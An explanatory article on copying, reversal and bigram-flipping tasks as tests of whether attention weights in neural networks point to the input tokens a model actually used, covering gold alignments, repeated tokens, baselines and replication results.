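# Copying, Reversal and Bigram Flipping as Tests of What Attention Learns

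## What attention weights are and why they need a test with known answers

Copying, reversal and bigram flipping are three artificial tasks for neural networks. The network receives a string of random tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or any other symbol from a fixed list) and has to write out the same tokens in the same order, backwards, or with each pair of neighbours swapped. Researchers use these tasks to study attention, the mechanism by which most current language models combine information from different places in a text. Attention gives a number, called a weight, to every position it can draw on, and people often interpret these weights as a record of what the model used. The three tasks let an experimenter check that interpretation, because the rule of each task determines which input token each output token comes from.

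### From scores to a weighted average

A neural network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention takes in one vector per position and returns a weighted average, with weights that the network computes anew for every input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation with three kinds of vector. The position receiving information has a query, and every position it might draw from has a key and a value. The network computes all three by multiplying its existing vectors by matrices learned in training. It uses the queries and keys only to calculate the weights, then uses those weights to average the values.

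The network starts by comparing the query with each key. The usual comparison is the dot product (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results), which gives position j a score sⱼ. A function called softmax then turns the n scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

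output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The number wⱼ is the attention weight of position j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one query sum to 1.

Suppose there are three positions, with scores 4, 1 and 1. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, the denominator is about 60, and the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The output is therefore mostly the first value vector. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 104, 101 and 101 would give the same weights, because a score that is higher by 3 always gets a weight about 20 times as large. The weights sum to 1, so raising the first score lowers the other two weights even though their scores haven't changed. Adding positions also lowers the existing weights. If one position has a score of 4 and thirty-one others have a score of 1, the first gets a weight of only 0.39.

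Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by the square root of the key length d. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which makes softmax put nearly all the weight on one position and leaves extremely small gradients for training. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the full calculation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The attention map is softmax(QKᵀ/√d), a table of weights with one row per query position and one column per position attended to.

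### Recurrent encoder-decoders and transformers

Two designs recur in the experiments. Both can be encoder-decoders, networks whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the output one token at a time.

In the older design, the encoder is recurrent. It reads the tokens in order and computes a hidden state at each step, a vector based on the previous hidden state and the new token. The term "hidden state" also covers any vector that a network computes for a position between input and output. Early translation systems compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and gave the decoder only that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they kept the hidden states of all positions and let the decoder compute a new weighted average of them for each output word. The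 decoder's own hidden state serves as the query, the encoder's hidden states serve as both keys and values, and a small neural network computes the scores instead of a dot product. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the score on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, out of 100) rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, and the hidden state at each position joins the two results. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, used the same general design for copying, reversal and bigram flipping. The encoder reads in both directions, the decoder runs forwards only, and dot-product attention connects the two.

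The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced, is a stack of layers with no recurrence. Each layer takes one vector per position and computes a new one, using an attention step and then a small network that processes each position separately. The attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, so different heads can attend to different positions. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder. A mask stops the decoder from attending to output positions it has not generated yet. Because nothing in this scheme depends on word order, the model also adds a position code to each token's vector before the first layer.

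A skip connection around every step adds the step's input to its output. Each step therefore adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and a token's own vector can travel up the stack at its own position without passing through any attention weight. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at a position as a running sum of everything the earlier layers added, and the heads as devices that move information from one position's sum to another's. The paper covers decoder-only transformers, the form that many modern language models take, where a single stack handles input and output as one sequence.

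A recurrent encoder-decoder of the kind described above produces one attention map per example, while the original transformer produces 144. The transformer has six encoder layers with one attention step each and six decoder layers with two each, and every step has eight heads. Anyone who describes "the attention" of a transformer therefore has to choose some of these maps or combine them.

In both designs, the columns of an attention map are usually labelled with the input tokens, but the weights apply to hidden states, which can also contain information from neighbouring tokens. Pruthi and colleagues remark that practitioners often overlook this. In the bidirectional recurrent encoder, the state at position 5 can contain information from the whole input. In a transformer, the first layer attends to vectors that each represent a single token and its position, but later layers attend to vectors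 that already mix information from several tokens. A weight of 0.91 in the column for token 5 means that the hidden state at position 5 received 0.91 of the total weight, but the information in that state may have come from other tokens.

### Why people read the weights as an explanation

This reading of attention weights began with translation. Statistical translation systems had long used word alignments, which record the source words that each translated word corresponds to. Bahdanau and colleagues presented their weights as a soft version of these alignments, in which the weight of a source word is the probability that the output word is a translation of it. The maps they printed support this. Most of the weight ran along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, and it left the diagonal where the order differed. For example, the model translated "European Economic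 Area" as "zone économique européenne", with the weight for "zone" on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European".

From there the habit spread to tasks with no alignment, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that self-attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, and they printed example attention maps in an appendix. Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the argument did not rule it out. The question was still contested in 2026, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026).

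### Why ordinary text cannot settle the matter

Checking whether attention picks out the words a prediction needed requires knowing which words those were, and for ordinary text nobody does. Evidence in a document is usually redundant. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) gives the example of a question about sports in which any one of several sentences would be enough to classify the topic. If attention falls on one of these sentences and skips the others, it is hard to call that right or wrong. Serrano and Smith say the gold standard for their classifiers would be the smallest set of attention weights whose removal changes the decision. Finding that set for certain means trying every subset, and a text with 20 items has over a million subsets.

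So researchers use substitutes. One is human judgement about which words matter, but people judge what would convince them, and the model may work differently. *ICE* (2026) compared agreement with human judgement against a measure of faithfulness (how well an explanation reflects what the model really computed) on a dataset of sentence pairs. It found practically no correlation, below 0.04 in absolute value for all three language models tested. Another substitute is to remove parts of the input and see how the output changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the effects of such removals as ground truth. This is reasonable, but when several sentences carry the same evidence, removing one may change nothing even if the model was using it. Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with removal and with another standard measure of importance, warned that neither should count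 as ground truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these substitutes rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ across tasks and models. When attention weights don't match one of them, the mismatch alone does not show which is wrong.

Translation looks more promising because output words have counterparts in the input, but the alignments that researchers compare attention with often come from another program. Pruthi and colleagues had no gold alignment for their English-to-German data and used a tool called Fast Align. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) used the same tool and found cases where attention did not match the alignment. Even a perfect alignment would be the wrong standard for some words. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", a model must look at "man" before it can choose between "le",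 "la", "les" and "l'". A strict alignment would link "l'" to "the" alone, so a comparison would wrongly count attention to "man" as a mistake. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found the same on a larger scale. Attention agreed closely with alignments for nouns, and the paper traced the differences elsewhere to context words that influence the translation.

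Random strings remove most of these difficulties. If the task is reversal and the input is 7 2 9, the first output token has to be 9, and a model can learn this only from the third input position. The experimenter drew each token at random, so the 7 and the 2 don't help predict the 9, and neither does grammar or general knowledge. The token in the third position is called the source token of the first output, and the gold alignment is the list of source positions for all outputs. Pruthi and colleagues chose their synthetic tasks because they knew precisely which input token was responsible for each output token.

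However, they knew from the task only which token's identity has to reach the output, not how it gets there inside the network. The encoder may have copied information about the 9 into the hidden state at position 2, and the decoder could then fetch it from there.

### Three questions to keep apart

Knowing what a task requires is not enough to know how a network does it, so we should separate three questions that discussions of attention often conflate.

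To measure whether attention lands on the source token, the experimenter trains a model and compares its attention map with the gold alignment. This comparison produces a number and involves no claim about causes.

An attention map cannot show whether the output depends on the attention. If the decoder's hidden state already holds the 9, the map may correctly show a weight of 0.91 on the third position even though that weight makes no difference to what the network writes. Testing this requires changing the attention and seeing whether the output changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, likewise treat maps as a good way to form hypotheses and intervention as the way to test them. Attention can also affect the output when it doesn't fall on the expected word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT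 Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that attention in translation transformers systematically missed the aligned word and fell mainly on uninformative source tokens. Those weights still regulated how much each prediction drew on the source sentence and how much on the words already written.

The remaining question is whether low attention shows that a token is unused. An auditor might want to conclude from small weights on "she" and "Ms." that a hiring model ignores gender. Answering yes to the other two questions would not justify this conclusion, because a model can depend on its attention and still receive a token by another path, such as neighbouring hidden states or, in a transformer, skip connections and other layers. Even within a single attention step, each weight is multiplied by a value vector, so a position with a small weight can dominate the result. In the example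 with scores 4, 1 and 1, the second position has a weight of 0.045. If its value vector is 30 times as long as the first position's, it contributes about 1.4 to the sum, while the first contributes 0.91.

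## Writing the task and its gold alignment

For an input of n tokens, copying, reversal and bigram flipping each pair every output position t, from 1 to n, with one source position in the input. Here are the three tasks for the six-token input 7 2 9 4 1 5:

| Task | Output | Source position of output t | Gold alignment for n = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 7 2 9 4 1 5 | t | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |
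| Reversal | 5 1 4 9 2 7 | n + 1 − t | 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Bigram flipping | 2 7 4 9 5 1 | t + 1 for odd t, t − 1 for even t | 2 1 4 3 6 5 |

The gold alignment depends on the string's length but not on its tokens, so a line of code can produce it for any number of examples. In an attention map, the source positions for copying form the diagonal, and those for reversal form the opposite diagonal. Those for flipping form a zigzag that alternates between one step to the right of the diagonal and one step to the left. Each input token is the source of exactly one output token.

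### Where the tasks come from

The three tasks appear together in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015). Copying is slightly older. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 16 synthetic tasks for comparing network designs, traces an early version to a 2014 paper on Neural Turing Machines, which are networks with an external memory.

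Grefenstette and colleagues studied memory in networks that had no attention over the input. They wanted to know whether recurrent networks could learn the long-range reorderings that occur in translation. Their baseline was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that has to carry the whole input in its hidden state. They compared it with LSTMs that had one of three external memories. A stack returns the newest item first, a queue returns the oldest item first, and a double-ended queue allows access from both ends.

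Each input token comes from a set of 128 meaningless symbols, and the training strings are 8 to 64 symbols long. The test set has 1,000 strings in the same length range and 1,000 longer ones, of 65 to 128 symbols. The table gives sequence accuracy, the share of outputs with no errors, first for the training lengths and then for the longer ones.

| Task | Best plain LSTM | With stack | With queue | With double-ended queue |
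| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 0.98, then 0.01 | 0.89, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Reversal | 0.95, then 0.04 | 1.00, then 1.00 | 0.44, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Bigram flipping | 0.54, then 0.02 | 0.44, then 0.00 | 0.55, then 0.55 | 0.55, then 0.53 |

Plain LSTMs nearly solved copying and reversal at the lengths they were trained on but failed almost completely on longer strings. As expected from the order in which they return items, the queue solved copying and the stack solved reversal. The double-ended queue solved both.

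No network got much more than half of the flipping strings right. Grefenstette and colleagues attribute this to the last two symbols, which the networks often got wrong. They guess that the networks learned to swap pairs but, about half the time, also tried to swap when they reached the end marker. The share of the output that comes before the first error fits this account. It was 0.98 for the queue on the longer strings. If the output has 96 symbols and an end marker, and the first error is in the second-to-last symbol, 94 of 97 tokens come before it, or 0.97. Sequence accuracy alone would misleadingly suggest that the networks had half learned the rule. Accuracy at each output position would have shown the problem directly.

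Pruthi and colleagues reused the three tasks to study attention, with 1,000 symbols, strings of up to 32 tokens and 100,000 training examples per task. Researchers still use copying and reversal. According to Zuhri and colleagues, reversal also appears as "reverse" and "palindrome". Their collection includes copying and reversal of 128-token strings but not bigram flipping. Its similarly named "flip-flop" task tests memory of the last stored value.

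### How far back the source token lies

A decoder-only transformer receives input and output as one sequence, so we can work out how far back it has to look. Put the n input tokens at positions 1 to n and a separator, a special symbol that marks the end of the input, at position n + 1. Output t is then at position n + 1 + t. But the network predicts each token at the position just before it, because the token itself isn't there yet. The query that needs the source of output t is therefore at position n + t, and for the first output this is the separator. Subtracting the source position gives the distance:

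- copying: (n + t) − t = n
- reversal: (n + t) − (n + 1 − t) = 2t − 1
- flipping, odd t: (n + t) − (t + 1) = n − 1
- flipping, even t: (n + t) − (t − 1) = n + 1

For six tokens, the distances are 6 for every output in copying; 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 in reversal; and 5, 7, 5, 7, 5, 7 in flipping. The average is 6 in all three because each task uses the same six source positions in a different order. The tasks differ only in how the distance changes from one output to the next.

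In copying, the distance from an output token back to its source is the same throughout a string but changes with the string's length, so the choice of training lengths matters. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on strings of exactly 16 tokens, where a network can copy by always looking 16 positions back. A network trained on mixed lengths can't rely on one fixed distance, so it has to use the string's length, count from the start, or search for the right place by content.

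In reversal, the distance back to the source token at a given output step is the same for strings of any length, but it grows by two with every output. The first output copies the token next to the separator, and the last copies a token 2n − 1 positions back. Reversal therefore tests whether the network can move its attention backwards through the input as it moves forwards through the output.

Flipping tests precision because the distance from each output to its source token alternates between two values that differ by only 2, so the network has to track whether the current output is the first or second of its pair. An attention map that splits its weight equally between the two tokens of the pair looks nearly right and puts half its weight on the source token, but it doesn't distinguish between the two. Flipping also catches a network that attends along the diagonal, which would be perfect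 for copying but is wrong for every output here.

Distance is not a measure of difficulty, at least for recurrent networks. In the experiments of Grefenstette and colleagues, the best plain LSTM got through 50% of the output on average before its first mistake in copying but only 13% in reversal, even though reversal begins with the nearest symbol.

All these distances assume that the network finds the source token by its place in the input, or by position lookup. It could instead use context matching, which means finding the tokens it has just written in the input and taking what comes next. When copying, after writing 7 2, it would find the 2 in the input and take the 9 that follows. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. For reversal, the network would have to take the token before the match, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) proposes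 "anti-induction" heads that would do so. Flipping is more awkward because the next source is one place to the left of the match after the first token of an output pair, but three places to the right after the second. In the example, the network writes 2, steps left to 7, then jumps from 7 to 4. Both methods lead to the same source positions, so an attention map that agrees with the gold alignment doesn't show which one the network used.

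### What a correct output proves

Because the strings are random, accuracy alone can show that information about the source token reached the output. Suppose the experimenter draws every input token independently from V symbols, all equally likely. If no information about the source token has reached the output, the network's choice is independent of that token, and the chance that they match is

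P(match) = Σ P(the network writes v) × P(the source token is v) = Σ P(the network writes v) × 1/V = 1/V

where the sums run over all V symbols. The last step holds because the network's probabilities add up to 1, whatever they are. No guessing strategy does better. If token accuracy, the share of single output tokens that are right, is above 1/V by more than luck can explain, then information about the source token must have reached the output. The threshold is 6.25% with 16 symbols and 0.1% with 1,000.

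Researchers use the same reasoning to examine language models that have already been trained on ordinary text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a probe in which the model reads a string of random tokens twice in a row. The first half is unpredictable, but the model can predict the second half by copying from the first. (There is no separator here, so the source is n − 1 positions back instead of n.)

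The argument depends on how the experimenter draws the tokens. If some symbols are more common than others, a network can write the most common one every time, and the threshold rises to that symbol's frequency. If the tokens aren't independent, the neighbours of the source token carry information about it. Feeding the network the correct earlier outputs, a common shortcut in training and testing, doesn't weaken the argument, because those outputs are copies of other input tokens and no token in these tasks is a source twice.

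However, high accuracy does not show how the information reached the output. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained recurrent encoder-decoders to copy and reverse strings of six tokens from 20 symbols. The decoder worked from the encoder's final hidden state, a vector of 256 numbers, and every network reached perfect accuracy without needing attention. Longer strings and more symbols make it harder to pass all the information through the final hidden state. Six tokens from 20 symbols amount to about 26 bits, while 32 tokens from 1,000 symbols amount to about 319. A vector of a few hundred numbers can still hold that much, so an experimenter can't rule out this route by arithmetic alone and has to test for it.

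### When a token occurs more than once

When tokens are drawn independently, the same token can appear twice in a string, which makes the gold alignment less clear. For example, in copying the input 7 2 9 7 1 5, the source of the first output is position 1, but position 4 also holds a 7. If the network takes its 7 from position 4, the output is correct, but its attention is scored as wrong against the gold alignment.

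For any given token, each of the other n − 1 tokens differs from it with probability 1 − 1/V. The chance that at least one is identical, so that the token has a twin, is

1 − (1 − 1/V)ⁿ⁻¹

How much this lowers the measured attention depends on how the network chooses among twins. Consider the case where a head scores positions only by the token they hold. Twins then get equal weights. Even if all of the weight falls on copies of the right token, the true source position receives on average only

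(1 − (1 − 1/V)ⁿ) / (n/V)

The table gives both numbers for four published set-ups, using the longest training strings where lengths vary.

| Set-up | Symbols (V) | Length (n) | Chance of a twin | Average weight on the true source if twins share equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 1,000 | 32 | 3% | 0.98 |
| Zhang and McCoy | 20 | 6 | 23% | 0.88 |
| Grefenstette and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 39% | 0.79 |
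| Gopalani and Hu | 16 | 16 | 62% | 0.64 |

The problem of repeated tokens is negligible with 1,000 symbols. With 16 symbols and 16 positions, a network whose attention always finds the right symbol could score 0.64, which a reader might take to mean that a third of its attention had missed. At the extreme, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests copying with only two different tokens, so practically every token appears more than once.

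The simplest remedy is a larger vocabulary. The chance of a twin is roughly (n − 1)/V when it is small, so keeping it below 1% takes about 3,100 symbols for strings of 32 tokens and about 6,300 for strings of 64. More symbols also lower the guessing threshold of 1/V. But they make training harder, because the network has to learn a vector for each symbol and sees each one less often.

Another remedy is to draw the tokens without replacement, so that no token occurs twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this, with 16 unique tokens in each sequence, to test whether pretrained language models can copy the token that followed an earlier pattern. However, the tokens are then no longer independent, because the source token cannot be any of the others. A network that has information about all the other input tokens can guess the source token with probability 1/(V − n + 1) instead of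 1/V. This hardly matters when the pool is large. One version of the paper's test uses pools of 703 tokens, and excluding the 15 others raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/703 to 1/688.

When a string has no repeated symbols and the pool is barely larger than the string, a correct output token does not prove that information from its source position reached the output. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) uses 150 symbols for copying strings of up to 150 unique tokens, so the longest strings contain every symbol exactly once. The network could then work out the last output token by elimination from the 149 it has already written, and guess the one before it with a probability of 1/2. With access to the other input tokens, it could in principle work out any output token without its source, though a network is unlikely to learn to do this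 for the whole string.

Unique tokens also make the task easier. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that an induction head can then match on the current token alone, because that token appears only once in the input. Transformers trained on up to 40 unique tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. With repeated tokens, the network has to match several tokens at once or use positions, and repeated runs of tokens can still mislead it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* therefore treats unique and repeated tokens as separate conditions, for both forward and backward copying. An experimenter who switches to unique tokens to get a cleaner gold alignment may be studying a different method of copying.

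The third option is to leave the strings alone and score the attention twice, once with the gold alignment and once with a lenient key that counts the weight on any token identical to the source. There is good reason to count this weight, since a model that confuses two positions holding the same letter still copies the right letter, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Copying Under Repetition*. But a lenient key is also easier to satisfy by accident. With n positions and V symbols, equal attention to every position would score 1/n under the gold alignment and (1 + (n − 1)/V)/n under the lenient key. For 16 positions and 16 symbols, these scores are 0.06 and 0.12. The lenient key also can't distinguish a head that treats identical tokens as interchangeable from one that attends to the wrong position and finds the same letter there by chance.

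A large vocabulary is the best default for a new experiment because it keeps the tokens independent and leaves only one position to count. The lenient key is useful for existing models with few symbols. If the two scores are close, twins don't explain the attention that missed the source.

### Lengths, separators and test strings

String length also affects whether the gold alignment is right. Bigram flipping needs strings of even length, since the last token of an odd string has no partner. Both Grefenstette and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues used only even lengths for this task. An odd string's last token could instead stay in place, but that would add an exception to the rule at the end of the string, where the networks of Grefenstette and colleagues already had trouble.

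When input and output share one sequence and lengths vary, a separator that never appears in the strings must mark where the input ends. Gopalani and Hu, for example, copy and reverse strings of the numbers 1 to 16 and use 0 as the separator. Each extra marker between input and output moves the source one position further back. Guo and colleagues use two markers, one to end the input and one to start the copy, so for an input of length n, the source in copying is n + 1 positions back instead of n.

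Many set-ups also require the network to write an end marker after the last token. The end marker is not a copy of any input token, so it has no place in the gold alignment, and the experimenter should leave out its row when measuring attention. It can still count towards accuracy, as it does for Grefenstette and colleagues. Guo and colleagues describe a transformer that handles the end marker in the same way as the other tokens. It always retrieves the item one place after the last one it copied. After the final token, that item is the marker that ends the input, which the network then turns into an end marker for the output.

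The one-step shift between a query and its output is probably the easiest detail to get wrong. Zuhri and colleagues state that the network predicts each output token at the position immediately before it. Plotting software usually labels each row of an attention map with the token at the query's position. In copying, the row labelled with output token 3 therefore shows the attention used to predict output token 4, and a perfect network puts its weight in that row on input token 4. Someone who reads the row as the attention used to predict output token 3 will find the weight one column off. Since no two outputs share a source token, this mistake would give a perfect network a score of about 0.

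With pretrained language models, each symbol also has to be a single token. Their tokenizers may merge neighbouring characters, so that a string like 7294 becomes one or two tokens. The model would then receive fewer positions than the gold alignment has entries, and there would be no separate column for the 2. Drawing the symbols from the model's own list of tokens avoids this. Networks trained from scratch don't have this problem, though their encodings can still differ. Grefenstette and colleagues gave input and output symbols separate vectors, so their networks also had to learn which output symbol corresponded to which input symbol.

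Finally, the test strings must be new. If a network has seen a string in training, it may recognise it from a few tokens and produce the rest from memory, and accuracy above 1/V would then not prove that it used the source token. Long strings are easy to keep new. Grefenstette and colleagues put the number of possible training strings at close to 10¹³⁵, and Gopalani and Hu draw 256 new strings at every training step, so training and test results are practically the same. Zhang and McCoy split 50,000 strings into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. With 20 symbols there are 64 million possible six-token strings, so the chance that a given test string is also in the training set is only about 1 in 1,600. But there are only 1,000 strings of three digits, and 50,000 random draws would cover practically all of them, so an experimenter who includes very short strings has to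 remove the duplicates.

### Outputs with two source tokens

The same approach works when an output depends on more than one input token. Gopalani and Hu mainly study moving-window sums, in which each output is the sum of two neighbouring input tokens. The first output is a copy of the first input token, and for every later output

yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. They use p = 17 and strings of 16 numbers, each between 1 and 16. The input 7 2 9 4 1 5 would give 7 9 11 13 5 6, and a pair such as 12 and 9 gives 21 − 17 = 4. The gold alignment now lists positions i − 1 and i for output i, except for the first output, which has only position 1. With one separator, these two source tokens are n + 1 and n positions back. Equal weights on n positions would put 2/n on them together. The task does not determine how a network should divide its weight between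 the two, so a split of 0.7 and 0.3 is no more wrong than an even one.

The information argument also carries over, now for both tokens. For a network that has only xᵢ₋₁, 16 sums are still equally likely, one for each value of xᵢ, so it can guess correctly at most 1/16 of the time. The same holds for a network that has only xᵢ. A network with neither token does best by guessing 0, which is also correct 1/16 of the time, because 16 of the 256 possible pairs add up to 17 and every other remainder comes from only 15 pairs. Accuracy above 6.25% on the later outputs therefore requires information about both source tokens.

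But the network could in principle reconstruct xᵢ₋₁ from the outputs already in the sequence and take only xᵢ from the input. The first output equals x₁ and the second equals x₁ + x₂, so their difference gives x₂, and the network could recover later inputs the same way. Attention to a single input position would then be enough for a correct sum. This cannot happen in copying, reversal or flipping, because the earlier outputs contain no information about the next source token.

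## Choosing comparison models: trained, uniform and no attention

A network can produce the right output either by fetching each token through attention or by carrying the whole string in its hidden states. To tell which it does, experimenters train other networks that differ from it only in their attention and measure how much less accurate they are.

Pruthi and colleagues trained three versions of their recurrent encoder-decoder as baselines for networks they trained to keep attention off the source token. With trained attention, the network learns the attention weights. With uniform attention, each of the n input positions gets weight 1/n. With no attention, the decoder has to write the whole output from only the encoder's final hidden state.

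Trained and uniform attention both give the decoder a mixture of all the encoder's hidden states at every output step. If trained attention does better, the learned weights helped. Comparing uniform attention with no attention shows whether the decoder benefits from continuing to receive information from the encoder as it generates the output.

### Three recurrent networks on three tasks

The encoder and decoder are GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with hidden states of 512 numbers. The test set for each task has 100,000 new strings of up to 32 tokens, drawn from 1,000 symbols as in training. During training, the decoder received the correct previous token about half the time and its own previous output otherwise. During testing, it always output the token with the highest predicted probability.

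The table gives token accuracy followed by attention mass, which is the total attention weight on the source token averaged over outputs and examples. Both are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Attention | Flipping | Copying | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 100.0 / 94.5 | 99.9 / 98.8 | 100.0 / 94.1 |
| Uniform | 97.8 / 5.2 | 93.8 / 5.2 | 88.1 / 4.7 |
| None | 96.4 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 0.0 |

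The networks with trained attention made almost no mistakes and put nearly all their attention weight on the source token. Uniform attention gives each of the n positions a weight of 1/n, which is the chance level, so the 5.2% on the source token corresponds to about 19 positions.

In the lower two rows, networks that couldn't choose where to attend, or had no attention at all, still got between 84% and 98% of the tokens right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Without attention, the encoder has to store the whole string in its final state, and the decoder produces the output from that state one token at a time. The final state has 512 numbers, which is more than enough to hold the 319 bits of the longest strings.

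Uniform attention adds the average of all the encoder's states. This average can preserve the order of the tokens, because a recurrent encoder can represent a token differently depending on where it occurs. An average of plain token vectors would lose the order, since 7 2 9 and 9 2 7 have the same average. The decoder receives the same average at every step, so it still has to keep track of which token comes next.

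None of the three tasks therefore requires attention. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that networks of this size, with this amount of training, make fewer mistakes when they can learn their attention weights. The network with trained attention also has recurrent states, like the others. It may carry much of the string in them and need attention only for the rest, and comparing separately trained networks can't rule this out.

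Without attention, the network's accuracy is 12 points higher on flipping than on copying, which is puzzling because both tasks require it to remember the same amount. Shorter strings don't seem to be the reason, because uniform attention has a mass of 5.2% in both tasks, and that number depends only on string length. Pruthi and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

The equal scores for copying and reversal are easier to understand, because the encoder reads the string in both directions. If we reverse the input, the forward-reading network receives what the backward-reading one did, and vice versa. Copying 7 2 9 is then the same problem as reversing 9 2 7, with the two networks' roles swapped. Neither task should be harder than the other, as long as the decoder starts from the final states of both networks.

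An encoder that reads only forwards has no such symmetry. Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained such encoder-decoders and found that, without attention, reversal was easier than copying. Wang attributes this to the first outputs in reversal being close to their sources, which helps training get started. Reversal isn't always easier, though, as the LSTMs of Grefenstette and colleagues did slightly better on copying than on reversal.

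### Which differences hold up

By the symmetry argument, uniform attention should also do equally well on copying and reversal, but the table gives 93.8% for copying and 88.1% for reversal. A replication suggests this gap means little. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiments with the original code and the same five random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting weights and other random choices). They also obtained the standard deviations of the original runs. The table below gives the mean token accuracy and standard deviation for the networks without trained attention.

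| Task and attention | Pruthi and colleagues | Habacker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flipping, uniform | 97.8 ± 0.3 | 95.1 ± 1.9 |
| Flipping, none | 96.4 ± 0.9 | 96.4 ± 1.0 |
| Copying, uniform | 93.8 ± 2.5 | 79.3 ± 4.2 |
| Copying, none | 84.1 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 6.4 |
| Reversal, uniform | 88.1 ± 3.8 | 80.8 ± 3.4 |
| Reversal, none | 84.1 ± 6.0 | 87.2 ± 3.4 |

Trained attention has a solid advantage over the other two models. In the replication, it reached 100% on all three tasks, with an attention mass of about 94% each time. Uniform attention did better than no attention on every task in the original study but worse on every task in the replication, so these experiments don't show whether an unweighted average of the encoder's states helps.

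For copying with uniform attention, the two studies differ by 14.5 points, several times more than the spread between seeds would explain. Habacker and colleagues report the discrepancy but did not find its cause. Copying and reversal are still nearly equal in the replication, as the symmetry argument predicts, at 79.3% and 80.8% with uniform attention and 87.3% and 87.2% without attention.

### From single tokens to whole strings

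A token accuracy of 84.1% sounds like a network that has almost learned the task. But it means about five mistakes in a string of 32 tokens. If mistakes were independent and each token had the probability p of being right, a string of n tokens would be entirely right with the probability

P(whole string right) = pⁿ

For strings of 16 tokens, the networks without attention would get about 56% of the strings right in flipping (0.964¹⁶) and about 6% in copying and reversal (0.841¹⁶). The networks with uniform attention would get 70% right in flipping, 36% in copying and 13% in reversal. For strings of 32 tokens, the networks without attention would drop to 31% in flipping and 0.4% in the other two tasks.

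Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however. In testing, the decoder continues from its own output, so one wrong token can cause more. We can still put limits on the sequence accuracy. Suppose all strings have n tokens. A wrong string contains at least one wrong token and at most n, so

1 − n(1 − p) ≤ sequence accuracy ≤ p

When strings are 16 tokens long and token accuracy is 96.4%, sequence accuracy must lie between 42% and 96%. When token accuracy is 84.1%, sequence accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 84%. Pruthi and colleagues' token accuracies therefore don't show whether their networks without attention copied most strings perfectly or hardly any.

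Wang trained the networks on 10,000 strings of 6 to 15 letters and measured sequence accuracy directly. The table gives the percentage of new strings in the same length range that they got entirely right. "Simple" means a recurrent network without the gates that help GRUs and LSTMs retain information.

| Network | Copying, with attention | Copying, without | Reversal, with attention | Reversal, without |
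| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 99.97 | 42.82 | 99.98 | 99.55 |
| GRU | 100.00 | 70.46 | 99.87 | 88.46 |
| LSTM | 100.00 | 77.57 | 99.88 | 92.85 |

These strings are shorter than those of Pruthi and colleagues and use only 26 symbols, yet the GRU without attention failed to copy almost a third of them. Its accuracy also fell steadily as the strings got longer, which does not show up in an average over all lengths.

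With more training, networks without attention can do better than their scores in such a table. Wang tested this on a harder task, writing the input string twice in a row. Without attention, GRUs got 51% of the test strings right. With three times as many training strings and three times as many passes through them, they got 90%. Networks with attention still did better, at over 99%, with a twelfth of the training strings and about a ninth of the parameters. On this evidence, attention mainly lets networks learn from less data and with fewer parameters, and the size of its advantage depends on how much training the other networks receive.

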